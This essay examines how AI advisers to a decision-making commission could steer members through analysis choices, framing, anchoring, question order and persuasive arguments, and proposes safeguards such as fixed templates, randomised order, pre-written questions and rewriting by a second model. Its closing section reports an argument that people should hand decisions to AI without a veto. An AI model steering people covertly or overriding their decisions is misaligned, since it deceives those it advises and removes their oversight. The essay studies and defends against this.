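Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had four AI models carry out nearly 5,000 complete analyses. Each AI analyst received one of three datasets, a hypothesis about it and the exact quantity to estimate. One hypothesis was that football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. The instructions came in five versions, ranging from scepticism about the hypothesis to an order to maximise the evidence for it by any means. The share of analysts that found the hypothesis supported differed between these two extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending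 on the dataset.

That gap mostly reflects analysts obeying an order to find support. Results differed only modestly between analysts who were only told to expect the hypothesis to be true and those told to expect it to be false. An AI auditor that read the full record of every run rejected 57% of runs under the strongest order and 21% of the sceptics' runs, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

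In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that giving an AI agent a belief can be enough to sway its results. They gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. The agents' instructions were otherwise the same, including a request for a rigorous analysis. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and reported one. On all four questions, the agents' findings leaned towards the beliefs they had been given.

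The opposing agents got nearly the same results in the first round, but their results diverged as they went on. For example, two of them found the same negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The one with anti-immigration views treated it as a finding, while the other suspected that differences between countries explained it and tried more models. Each then tended to report a result that suited its belief. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers shuffled the immigration data to remove any real link.

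The amount of searching may explain why beliefs mattered more here than in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, though the two teams also used different models and measures. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, and a majority of a three-person panel with PhD-level statistical training passed 31 of a sample of 40. A clerk who reran the code would get the reported number but would not see the 99 other models.

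The commission's 1% chance of disaster could come from such an analysis. If defensible models give estimates from 0.3% to 3%, an adviser could choose a figure that favours either programme while appearing only to estimate a fact.

### Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that scientists can't avoid value judgements even when they deal only in facts. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner thought we need much stronger evidence to accept that a drug is free of a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting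 a hypothesis inductive risk.

The commission can calculate that, at a discount rate of r, B is better than A when the chance of the disaster is above 0.1% × (1 + r)¹⁰⁰.

| Discount rate | Chance of disaster above which B beats A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.27% |
| 2% | 0.72% |
| 3% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 13% |

An adviser that calls the risk "significant" has picked a threshold somewhere in this table without telling the members which.

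Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that the same hypothesis can bear on many decisions. A batch of polio vaccine, for example, might go to children or to pet monkeys, which call for different standards of safety. On this view the adviser should report "1%", and each member should compare it with her own threshold.

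Rudner had anticipated this reply. To report that the probability is 1%, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that the evidence supports 1%, and might be wrong about that too. In 2000, Heather Douglas showed that the problem starts earlier. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to decide whether doubtful tissue samples contained tumours. Overcounting tumours could lead to needless regulation, and undercounting them could endanger people. Any probability calculated from the study depends on those decisions, even if the person reporting it has no interest in the outcome. The AI agents' results support Douglas, since a belief shaped their estimates before anyone asked them what to do.

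Jeffrey's proposal still reduces the problem a good deal. Suppose the adviser reports that defensible analyses put the chance of disaster between 0.9% and 1.5%. The choice between those analyses changes the conclusion only for members whose discount rate is between about 2.2% and 2.7%, so the others don't need to know whether the adviser's estimate leaned one way. But the members still have to trust somebody's judgement about which analyses are defensible.

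### Values from the members, arithmetic from the adviser

The commission could choose the values itself. Before the adviser calculates anything, each member writes down what discount rate to use, whose deaths count and how to treat small chances. A simple program then applies the same formula to each member's values. If nine members choose rates of 0, 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3 and 5% and agree on everything else, the values of five members lead to B and those of the other four lead to A. Their debate can then focus on the discount rate.

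Few people have thought carefully about which discount rate to use, so the members should first see what each rate implies. At 3%, for example, one death today counts as much as 19 deaths a century from now. Someone who finds this unacceptable has a good reason to choose a lower rate. Changing the rate after seeing which programme scores higher is harder to defend, though a member may be more confident that A is right than that any particular rate is.

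The adviser can also leave the values open and report a break-even point, such as "B is ahead if you discount at less than 2.3% a year". This favours neither programme, and a clerk can check it by putting 2.3% into the formula. But a break-even point assumes that the other settings stay fixed. It falls to 0.9% if only a quarter of the disaster's victims count, and to 1.6% if everyone counts but the chance of the disaster is 0.5%. The adviser should report the result for every combination of settings and say which choices change the answer. The members shouldn't count the combinations that favour A as votes for A, because an adviser could add settings until most combinations favoured A.

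For the technical choices, the staff can write the analysis plan before anyone looks at the data. The two AI experiments suggest that the plan has to be detailed. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps between opposing agents even when they fixed the quantity to estimate in advance. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the full published method of one human team that had studied the red cards, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's. This was a single test, on a well-known study whose results the models may have seen in training, but the staff could test their own plan in a similar way. They could give it to many separate analysts, see how much the answers vary, and specify more precisely the steps that cause the variation.

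Members can also compare the adviser's result with what other analysts would have found. Miao and colleagues propose a measure called the m-value. For a reported result t₀,

m = 2 × min{share of analyses with results ≤ t₀, share with results ≥ t₀}.

The Agentic Bootstrap method estimates these shares by having AI agents with opposing and neutral beliefs analyse the same data many times. A reviewer then removes analyses with serious errors. For the immigration question, this left 4,392 analyses and cost about $100. One human team had reported a strongly negative effect with an m-value of 0.03, meaning that about 66 of the 4,392 analyses were at least as negative. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' and 17% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05.

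A steering adviser could learn to pass this test. On the immigration question, the central 95% of analyses ran from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one, so an adviser could report either and still have an m-value above 0.05. The members would learn more from all the results, 71% of which were negative. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing such a spread and the AI's exact instructions with every AI-generated analysis. The spread depends on the agents that run the analyses and their starting beliefs, so the staff should choose those too, and use models from a different developer than the adviser's.

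## Controlling the wording, the order and the questions

Once the members have chosen their values and a clerk has checked the sums, the adviser still has to put the results into words. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) showed how much wording can matter in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked 152 students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The first programme was the choice of 72% of the students.

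Another 155 students read the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although saving 200 of 600 people is the same as letting 400 die.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost counts a little less than the one before. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) quotes their later estimate that a gain of x has a value of about x^0.88. By this estimate, saving 200 people for certain is worth 106 and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 93, so the certain option looks better. When the same options are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths weigh 195 and a two-in-three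 chance of 600 deaths weighs 186, so the gamble looks better.

This framing effect is real, but about half as large as in the original experiment. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the experiment with 36 groups totalling 6,344 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 originally. In the *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, 66% of people chose the certain option when they read about lives saved and 37% when they read about deaths. Kühberger also describes experiments that varied the subject, the numbers and the probabilities, where the gap averaged about 26 percentage points. Other kinds of framing have much smaller effects. For example, messages that stress the benefits of doing something work about as well as messages that stress the harm of not doing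 it.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from the effects of wording. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave similar problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy. The philosophers chose the gamble 79% of the time when the outcomes were described as deaths and 32% of the time when they were described as lives saved. Academics from other fields did so 83% and 43% of the time. Requiring half the participants to pause and consider other ways of describing the case made no detectable difference.

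Kühberger argues that these reactions are not simply irrational, because people usually choose their words for a reason. Someone who calls a glass half full may be hinting that it was empty before, and someone who says that 200 people will be saved may be hinting that this is better than expected. If readers pick up such hints, an adviser that is not allowed to make recommendations can still imply one through its wording.

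### Two accurate summaries

Switching between "saved" and "die" probably wouldn't be enough to move the commission from A to B. If the options are described as lives saved, A is the certain gain, so members who prefer certain gains would choose it. If they are described as deaths, funding B means that 1,000 people certainly die now, so members who would gamble to avoid a certain loss would also choose A.

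An adviser that favours B could use another of Tversky and Kahneman's results. Most people preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. The researchers then described the same choice in two stages. Lives were at risk only if a particular virus carried the disease, and there was a 10% chance that it did. If so, one programme would certainly lose 75 lives and the other had an 80% chance of losing 100. Putting the 10% chance into an "if" clause led people to ignore it. They chose as if the virus were certain to be the cause, and preferred the second programme.

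The adviser could therefore summarise the commission's choice in either of these ways:

- "A is certain to save 1,000 people now, while B has a 99% chance of saving nobody and a 1% chance of saving a million people in 100 years."
- "If a disaster is coming in 100 years, which has a 1% chance, B will save a million people, while A will have saved 1,000 now."

Both sentences give the same numbers, and a clerk would approve both. The first makes A look safe and B look like a waste of money. The second leads members to picture the disaster and compare a million with a thousand.

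The adviser could also choose between relative and absolute risk. It could say that B reduces the chance of the disaster by 100%, or by one percentage point, which is about one chance in 10,000 each year over the century.

Single words can have a similar effect. Calling a decision "cruel" both describes it as causing suffering and condemns it. Philosophers call such words thick. The adviser could write that B "abandons" a thousand people or that A "gambles with" a million lives. The clerk can check that the thousand people would die, but not whether "abandons" is fair.

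### First numbers and last arguments

People's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect called anchoring. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* describes the classic demonstration, in which participants watched a wheel stop at 65 or 10, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 45% for those who saw 65 and 25% for those who saw 10. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other quantities, including the height of Mount Everest, and found effects of 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations.

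In the wheel experiment, anchors 55 apart produced medians 20 apart, a little over a third of the gap. If anchors affected the members' discount rates as strongly, mentioning 5% instead of 1% before they chose would raise their rates by about 1.5 percentage points. That could move someone from 1.5% to 3%, past the 2.3% at which A overtakes B.

Moral judgements also depend on the order of the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants judged the bridge version of the trolley problem and a version in which someone pulls a switch to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. Among those who saw the switch version first, 24% rated the two actions as equally good or bad, compared with 45% of those who saw the bridge version first. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* describes such effects as widespread in moral decisions.

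A rule such as "put the important facts first" wouldn't remove the problem, because later information sometimes counts for more. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, told people what someone had intended and what had resulted. People's judgements relied more on whichever they read last.

### AI summaries and autocomplete

Xu, Dash and colleagues (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2025) tested how a short AI summary affects people who can also see the material it summarizes. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of those results that covered only the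 benefits or only the harms.

People who read a summary of benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who read a summary of harms rated it 0.40 points lower. The ratings of the two groups that read summaries differed by about half a standard deviation. Only summaries of harms detectably changed people's intentions and policy views. Summaries at the top of the page affected attitudes more than those in the middle.

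The participants couldn't click on the results, and some pages contained false claims, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of accurate summaries. But people rarely click in real life either. Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* reports a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults' browsing. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits with a summary.

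Autocomplete can influence people with even less text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely as those without the assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

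beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* summarises two later experiments with 2,582 people, which also found that attitudes moved towards the AI's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions moved people more than ready-made arguments did, and that warning people about the bias, before or afterwards, didn't prevent the shift.

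One explanation is that people persuade themselves when they write an opinion in their own words. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), the suggestions may also have determined which ideas writers pursued, much as news coverage influences which issues the public considers important. That study was not strictly causal, but it gives the commission a reason to keep the adviser out of the software its members use to draft questions and opinions.

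### Honest answers to chosen questions

The choice of questions is probably the largest gap in a rule that allows only short, true answers. Suppose the commission asks its adviser three yes/no questions and then votes. Someone could give the commission either of these lists of questions.

| List that favours B | Answer | List that favours A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the disaster kill more people than A would save? | Yes | Is A certain to save lives? | Yes |
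| Would B remove the whole risk? | Yes | Will B probably make no difference? | Yes |
| Does B save more expected lives? | Yes | Would funding B leave 1,000 people to die now? | Yes |

Three yes/no answers carry at most three bits. But if the adviser may propose the questions, it can choose and order three from a list of twenty in 6,840 ways, and that choice can carry nearly 13 bits even if every answer is true.

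Control over when to stop is also powerful. Suppose there are twenty relevant questions, ten whose answers favour A and ten whose answers favour B, and the members ask them in random order. If they ask all twenty, the result is a tie. But someone who wants B funded and can end the session at any point will have a chance to stop with B two answers ahead 68% of the time, and three ahead 42% of the time.

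The wording of a question also affects the answer. In a 1941 experiment, 62% of Americans said their country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. The difference was larger when Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment.

The way someone divides up a decision also affects what people choose. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. One was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% took the certain gain and gambled on the loss, which gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which is better whatever happens because it gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When the researchers combined the options into one question for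 another group, all 86 people chose the better pair. A commission that decides on ten projects one by one could likewise end up with a plan that no member would choose as a whole.

### How the order of votes can decide the outcome

The order of questions can determine the outcome even if the adviser says nothing and every member is honest and consistent. Suppose the nine members hold the following views.

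| Members | "Every death counts equally, whenever it happens" | "If so, we should fund B" | "We should fund B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three | Yes | No | No |
| Three | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 6 to 3 | Yes, 6 to 3 | No, 6 to 3 |

If the members vote on the first two statements and treat the results as binding, they have to fund B, although six of them oppose it. If they vote on the third statement first, they fund A, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides whether they fund A or B.

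List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, studies decisions in which earlier answers constrain later ones. In the published version, List proves that under some conditions groups can't avoid this dependence on order, and that it lets people manipulate decisions by setting the agenda. Order can also affect the decisions of one person whose views conflict without her noticing. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, suggest that framing effects arise in a similar way, because different descriptions of a choice can lead people to consider the relevant statements in a different order.

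### Remedies for slanted wording and order

Warnings are easy to give, but they didn't work in the autocomplete experiments, and asking philosophers to reflect didn't work either, so the commission would do better to change what its members see.

**Fixed templates.** The staff could write a sentence with blanks, such as "Programme __ has a __% chance of preventing __ deaths, __ years from now, at a cost of __." The adviser fills in the numbers, and software rejects anything else. This rules out words like "abandons" and stops the adviser from hiding a probability in an "if" clause. The template still frames the choice, since it describes deaths prevented rather than deaths allowed, but everyone can inspect that framing in advance and the adviser can't change it to suit the case. The main drawback is that the template has no place for anything the staff didn't foresee, such as a promise the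 commission had already made to the thousand people. A blank for "other considerations" would let the adviser choose its words again.

**Both frames side by side.** In a study that Kühberger describes, Druckman told people that under the certain option "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger notes that nobody knows whether this was because people saw both words or both numbers. The commission's version might read: "A saves 1,000 people now and leaves a 1% risk that a million will die in 100 years. B removes that risk and leaves the 1,000 people to die now." This wording is longer, which matters under a tight word limit, and one programme still has to come first. The method also works best when there are only two ways to describe something. Risk can be given as relative or absolute, and over a year or a century, and adding the opposite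 of "cruel" doesn't cancel out the word.

**Random order.** The staff could show A first to about half the members and B first to the others. Each member would be as suggestible as before, but the adviser could no longer use the order to push them all in the same direction. The staff should fix the split at five to four, because with a coin toss for each of the nine members, there would be an 18% chance that seven or more got the same order. For someone who consults an adviser alone, a random order would still have an influence, but chance would decide its direction instead of the adviser.

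**Rewriting by a second system.** *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* recommends having a weaker model rephrase the adviser's output. The same model would also rephrase users' messages, so that the adviser learns less about them. Rephrasing users' messages may matter less, since tailoring arguments to individuals added little persuasion in the political experiments. The proposal also rules out training the adviser on user feedback in this set-up, presumably because the adviser could learn to write sentences that still persuade people after being rephrased.

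A rewriter can remove loaded words and flattery, but it will probably keep the adviser's choice of facts, and it may add mistakes or its own slant. If it changed the meaning of one sentence in a hundred, a 30-sentence report would have a 26% chance of containing at least one such change. For example, it might replace "a 1% chance" with "a small chance", which one member might read as 1% and another as 10%. A clerk who has no vote could compare the two versions and correct the numbers, although this takes time and exposes the clerk to the original. Like the system that runs the second search for studies, the rewriter should come from a different developer than the adviser, or it may share the adviser's slant and fail to remove it.

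### Questions written before any answer

To limit control over the agenda, the members can write the questions before they see any answers. Each member might submit two, without help from the adviser, and the staff would put all eighteen to it in random order. The members would receive every answer at once, so nobody could stop the session at a point that suited them. They should also decide beforehand whether to vote on the final choice or on the reasons for it, because voting on the choice may produce a decision that the majority's stated reasons contradict, while voting on the reasons may lead them to fund a programme that most of them oppose.

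This procedure moves control from the adviser to the members and staff, who may have favourites too. A member who wants B funded can submit two questions from the list that favours B. Giving everyone the same number of questions corrects for this only if the members are evenly split. If seven of the nine lean towards B at the start, most of the answers will probably support it. The staff could ask two people to write questions for each side, whatever their own views.

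The larger drawback is that the members can't follow up. If an answer reveals that B depends on a dam that nobody had mentioned, they can't ask who maintains it. The commission could allow a second round in which each member writes one more question after reading the first answers, again without help. The first answers would then influence what people ask next, but only once and in a way that the record would show. Even then, an adviser that noticed a problem none of the members had thought to ask about would have no permitted way to tell them.

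## What moral help remains without argument

Besides pointing out problems that nobody had noticed, a good moral adviser supplies facts, spots inconsistencies in what people believe, works out what their principles imply, offers thought experiments, conveys what a situation is like for the people in it, and gives a verdict. Limiting an adviser to short answers removes different parts of this help than limiting it to checkable ones.

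| Kind of help | One-word verdict | Anything, in replies of 50 words | Only cited facts, calculations and proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying facts | Only as answers to yes/no questions | A few at a time | Yes |
| Spotting an inconsistency | Can confirm it, but not explain it | Yes | Yes, among claims the user has written down |
| Drawing out consequences | No | The main ones | Yes, if they follow from logic, arithmetic or published evidence |
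| Raising an unnoticed consideration | No | Yes | Only if it is a fact or a premise in a proof |
| Offering a thought experiment | No | Yes, a short one | Only as a bare premise |
| Conveying what a situation is like | No | Barely | Only by citing accounts from people who were there |
| Giving a verdict | Yes | Yes | Only "B, if you accept these premises" |

Every rule makes it hard for an AI adviser to convey what a situation is like. This matters if *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* is correct that first-hand experience helps people gain moral understanding. But the commission doesn't need an AI for this, since it can invite someone who has lived through a flood. Losing thought experiments is more serious, because good ones are hard to find.

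### Singer's drowning child

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that well-off people have a duty to give money to famine relief. At the time, war, poverty and a cyclone had driven nine million people from their homes in East Bengal, now Bangladesh.

An adviser limited to facts and calculations could report most of the opening pages of Singer's paper. Keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, or about £52 each, and donors had given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, and expected to lose £440 million developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Singer concluded that the British government valued Concorde more than thirty times as highly as the refugees' lives. The adviser could calculate that the ratio is 29.8, but could not check whether "valued" is a fair word for it.

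An adviser limited to proofs could give the argument itself:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are very bad.
2. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.
3. By giving up clothes we don't need and sending the money to famine relief, we can prevent such suffering without sacrificing anything morally significant.
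4. So we ought to give the money.

A proof-checking kernel would accept this proof once somebody had written it out formally. But the proof depends almost entirely on the principle in line 2 and gives no reason to believe it. Singer illustrates the principle with someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. They ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant next to the child's death. The example takes 49 words, so even the 50-word cap from the debater experiments would allow it, but a rule that allows only facts, calculations and proofs would exclude it.

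Singer presents the pond as an application of the principle, but many readers probably accept the principle because it explains a judgement they are already sure of, that they should save the child. A kernel could not verify that step, since other principles explain the same judgement, such as "help people in danger who are close by" or "help when nobody else can". Singer argues against both limits, saying that distance doesn't matter in itself and that a bystander's duty to the child would be no weaker if other people were also there doing nothing.

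An adviser could bring the child back by proving that three claims can't all be true:

- A passer-by must save the drowning child, even at the cost of muddy clothes.
- Well-off people do nothing wrong when they buy clothes they don't need instead of paying to keep a refugee alive.
- No morally important difference separates the two cases.

A proofs-only rule therefore allows the comparison if the adviser chooses the claims. Having the members write every claim themselves is the best protection against misleading theorems, but they also lose the adviser's thought experiments.

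### Whether a reader could rebuild the comparison

Suppose a reader in 1971 had only the facts and a program that checked her stated principles for conflicts. If she had written "I should help people in serious danger when it costs me little" and "I do nothing wrong by spending all my spare money on myself", the program would find a conflict as soon as she entered the figure of £52. She would reach Singer's conclusion, or at least the problem he raised, without his pond example. If she had written "I should help people near me", the program would find nothing. Most people have never written down either principle, and the pond example is useful because it still draws a firm judgement from them.

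Singer's argument relied on a common moral intuition. Love of All Wisdom's *Of drowning children near and far I* (2015) points out that the ancient Chinese philosopher Mencius also imagined a child in danger of drowning, to show that people are naturally compassionate. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle* (1997), Singer reports that his students unanimously agree that they would have to rescue the child. The refugees' situation was also public knowledge. Yet few people in 1971 thought it wrong not to give, and Singer believed that people buying new clothes did not even think of giving the money away instead.

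So most people who knew the facts and shared the judgement about the child had apparently not connected the two. Some may have seen the connection and chosen to ignore it, in which case they lacked willingness rather than an argument. But the history suggests that a reader given only facts and a consistency check would usually not work out the comparison alone.

The adviser could do much of the reasoning for her by choosing which facts to put side by side. A £13 coat costs as much as keeping one refugee alive for three months. A clerk can check that sentence, and it contains a good part of Singer's comparison. Today an adviser could also report, as a cited fact, that Singer compared the refugees to a drowning child. A facts-only rule is certain to exclude only comparisons that nobody has made yet.

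### Reasons to keep arguments out

Some philosophers think that moral understanding has to be one's own. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) calls a bare moral verdict, such as "it is wrong to eat animals", pure moral testimony. Someone who accepts such a verdict on trust may gain knowledge but not understanding. On Hills's account, a person who understands why something is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, reach the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. A member who votes for B only because the adviser named it can't do these things, and will be no better prepared for next year's choice between C and D.

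Hills also thinks such a member's vote would lack moral worth even if B were right. She compares the member to a shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change only because somebody said to. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

This is an objection to relying on verdicts, though, not to hearing arguments. Hills accepts moral advice that people assess critically, and thinks a virtuous person will be willing to talk moral problems through. The tightest restriction, which allows only "A" or "B" as an answer, produces the kind of testimony she distrusts. Her view would support a ban on arguments only if members accepted arguments the way they accept verdicts. A member has probably done that if they can repeat the adviser's case for B but can't tell what it implies when the numbers change.

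Other philosophers think Hills asks too much. Philosophy, et cetera's *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that relying on testimony is often less than ideal, but denies that people would understand more by disregarding a reliable source, since they can accept the answer now and work out the reasons later. Hills describes Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it in subtle cases. Jones thinks he should take the word of the women who do recognise it, and Hills agrees that people with poor moral judgement may do better to defer. Jones and Schroeter (2014) add that people who refuse to accept any moral reason second-hand put their ability to deliberate with others at risk.

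Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, rejects the explanation based on understanding, but still thinks there is usually something wrong with moral deference. Fileva argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, and that they are more likely to find the truth together than by following an authority. Suppose each of the commission's nine members would choose correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote would then be right about 73% of the time, slightly more often than if they all deferred to an adviser that was right 70% of the time. Deference would improve their decisions only if the adviser was right more than about 73% of the time, or if the members' judgements were much less independent.

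Another reason to keep arguments out is that a bad one can be very hard to detect. Singer gives this example: if everyone in circumstances like mine gave £5, the refugees would have enough; I have no reason to give more than others in the same circumstances; so I have no obligation to give more than £5. Singer says both premises are true and the argument looks sound. But the conclusion holds only if the others actually give their £5, and they won't. A kernel would reject the argument because the conclusion doesn't follow, but a reader in a hurry might accept it.

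Most moral arguments are never that precise, so readers have to rely on their own alertness. Suppose a member notices the flaw in 99 bad arguments out of 100. An adviser that can think of 1,000 bad arguments for B has about ten whose flaws she will miss, and if it can predict which ones, it will use only those. Goldhaber, who hopes for wise AI advisers, lists "convincing but not wise arguments" among the risks in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*.

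Thought experiments are easy to produce for any side. An adviser that favours A could ask the members to imagine a thousand people drowning in front of them while they leave to repair a dam that has a 99% chance of lasting the century. An adviser that favours B could ask them to imagine the survivors of the disaster reading the minutes of this meeting. Both pictures fit the facts, and neither gives the members any new information about A or B.

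### Reasons to let arguments in

A reader can judge an argument without trusting its source. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, illustrate this with two people deciding whether to go for a walk. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she has to rely on him. If he points out of the window, she sees the rain for herself. The first is deference, and the second is what they call inspiration. Inspiration works even when the speaker knows nothing, as in their example where Rahij makes his usual joke that Sonja's paper has the statistics wrong, and she thinks back and finds a real mistake.

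If this is right, banning arguments is counterproductive, because it removes the part of the advice that members can assess for themselves. They can then only defer to the verdict or ignore it.

The weakness of the comparison is that a moral argument can't be confirmed by an observable fact such as rain. Sonja can see that the street is wet, but a member who considers what the adviser points out sees only that an argument seems convincing, and the adviser has chosen what to point out. How much this matters depends on the gap in skill between them. People learn a great deal by arguing with someone slightly better than they are, but their own judgment protects them much less against an adviser that can predict all their objections. The puzzle experiments are consistent with both points, since conversation helped students distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but wrong advice also became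 more persuasive.

Supporters of argument can also point to what it has achieved. According to Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, Singer's essay has been very influential in shaping humanitarian ideas and helped to inspire the modern effective giving movement. An adviser that could only state the cost of keeping a refugee alive would probably not have had that effect. People who think Singer was right will see this influence as moral progress, while those who think he missed an important difference between the pond and Bengal will think a clever comparison led people astray.

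Verdicts may also do little to move people to act. Hills discusses an objection by the philosopher Robert Howell, who points out that someone can learn on good authority that giving to the needy is right and still not feel moved to give. The pond example gives people something to feel, which makes it better moral help but also a better tool for steering them.

A ban on arguments from AI would leave people free to argue with one another, as Singer did. They would lose only the arguments they would not have found without AI, or would have found much later. That loss is small as long as AI advisers reason about ethics no better than good philosophers do. If the advisers become much better, the loss would be much larger, but their mistakes would also be harder to spot.

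### Advisers that apply the user's own values

The philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, describe software that takes moral criteria from its user, gathers the relevant facts and recommends the option that best fits those criteria. Someone who cares about animals could ask it to find a suitable restaurant, and someone who cares about the environment could ask which bin to use for an empty cup. Each recommendation amounts to "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Giubilini and Savulescu argue that this respects people's autonomy and helps them meet their own moral standards, which they often fail to do for lack of time or information.

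Such an adviser would be very good at supplying facts and drawing out consequences, but it would seldom challenge anyone. It would never mention Bengal to a user whose criteria cover only her own country. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai object that it helps only people who already have the right values, and that if it stopped working, those people would be no better at moral reasoning than before.

The software could steer people too, through the rules it infers. Few people can state their moral principles, so Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that it could ask what they think about particular situations and work out rules from the answers. Suppose a user says that a passer-by must save the drowning child. The software could infer "help anyone in mortal danger" or "help anyone nearby in mortal danger". Both fit her answer, but only the first would lead it to recommend giving to Bengal. The software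 should therefore show her every simple rule that fits her answers and let her choose one before it applies any.

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang 2025) proposes an adviser that reasons together with its user. It keeps one model of the user as she is and another of who she wants to become, and asks about the gap between them. Suppose she used to believe she should give away most of her spare income, and now says this demands too much. She may have found a real objection, or she may want an excuse. The adviser asks what has changed and whether she has met such demands before. The adviser and the user both have to give reasons for what they say, and she makes the decision.

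This adviser could offer nearly every kind of help in the table, but only by talking at length with someone it knows well. Lang wants it to expect a fuller justification when a change of values is sudden, large and poorly explained. That is sensible if the adviser is honest, but an adviser that favoured B could treat every move towards A as sudden and every move towards B as natural, and a member would notice only that it asked good questions.

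Lang recognizes that an adviser could shape the values it is supposed to serve. One response is to let users decide how much influence they want, with a cautious default for those who have no strong view. At its most cautious, the adviser would use only text and state only facts, worded to bias people as little as possible. So although Lang defends moral conversation with AI, Lang's position comes close to a facts-only rule for users who have not asked for more.

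### Handing the decision to the AI

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog reaches almost the opposite conclusion. The blogger fears that people will ignore a correct adviser, whereas supporters of restriction fear that they will follow a mistaken one. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their money to charity, rarely change how they live. The remaining moral errors are likely to be those people least want to correct, so the most important advice would also be the least welcome. Giving people a veto over the decisions of a wiser AI would be like giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

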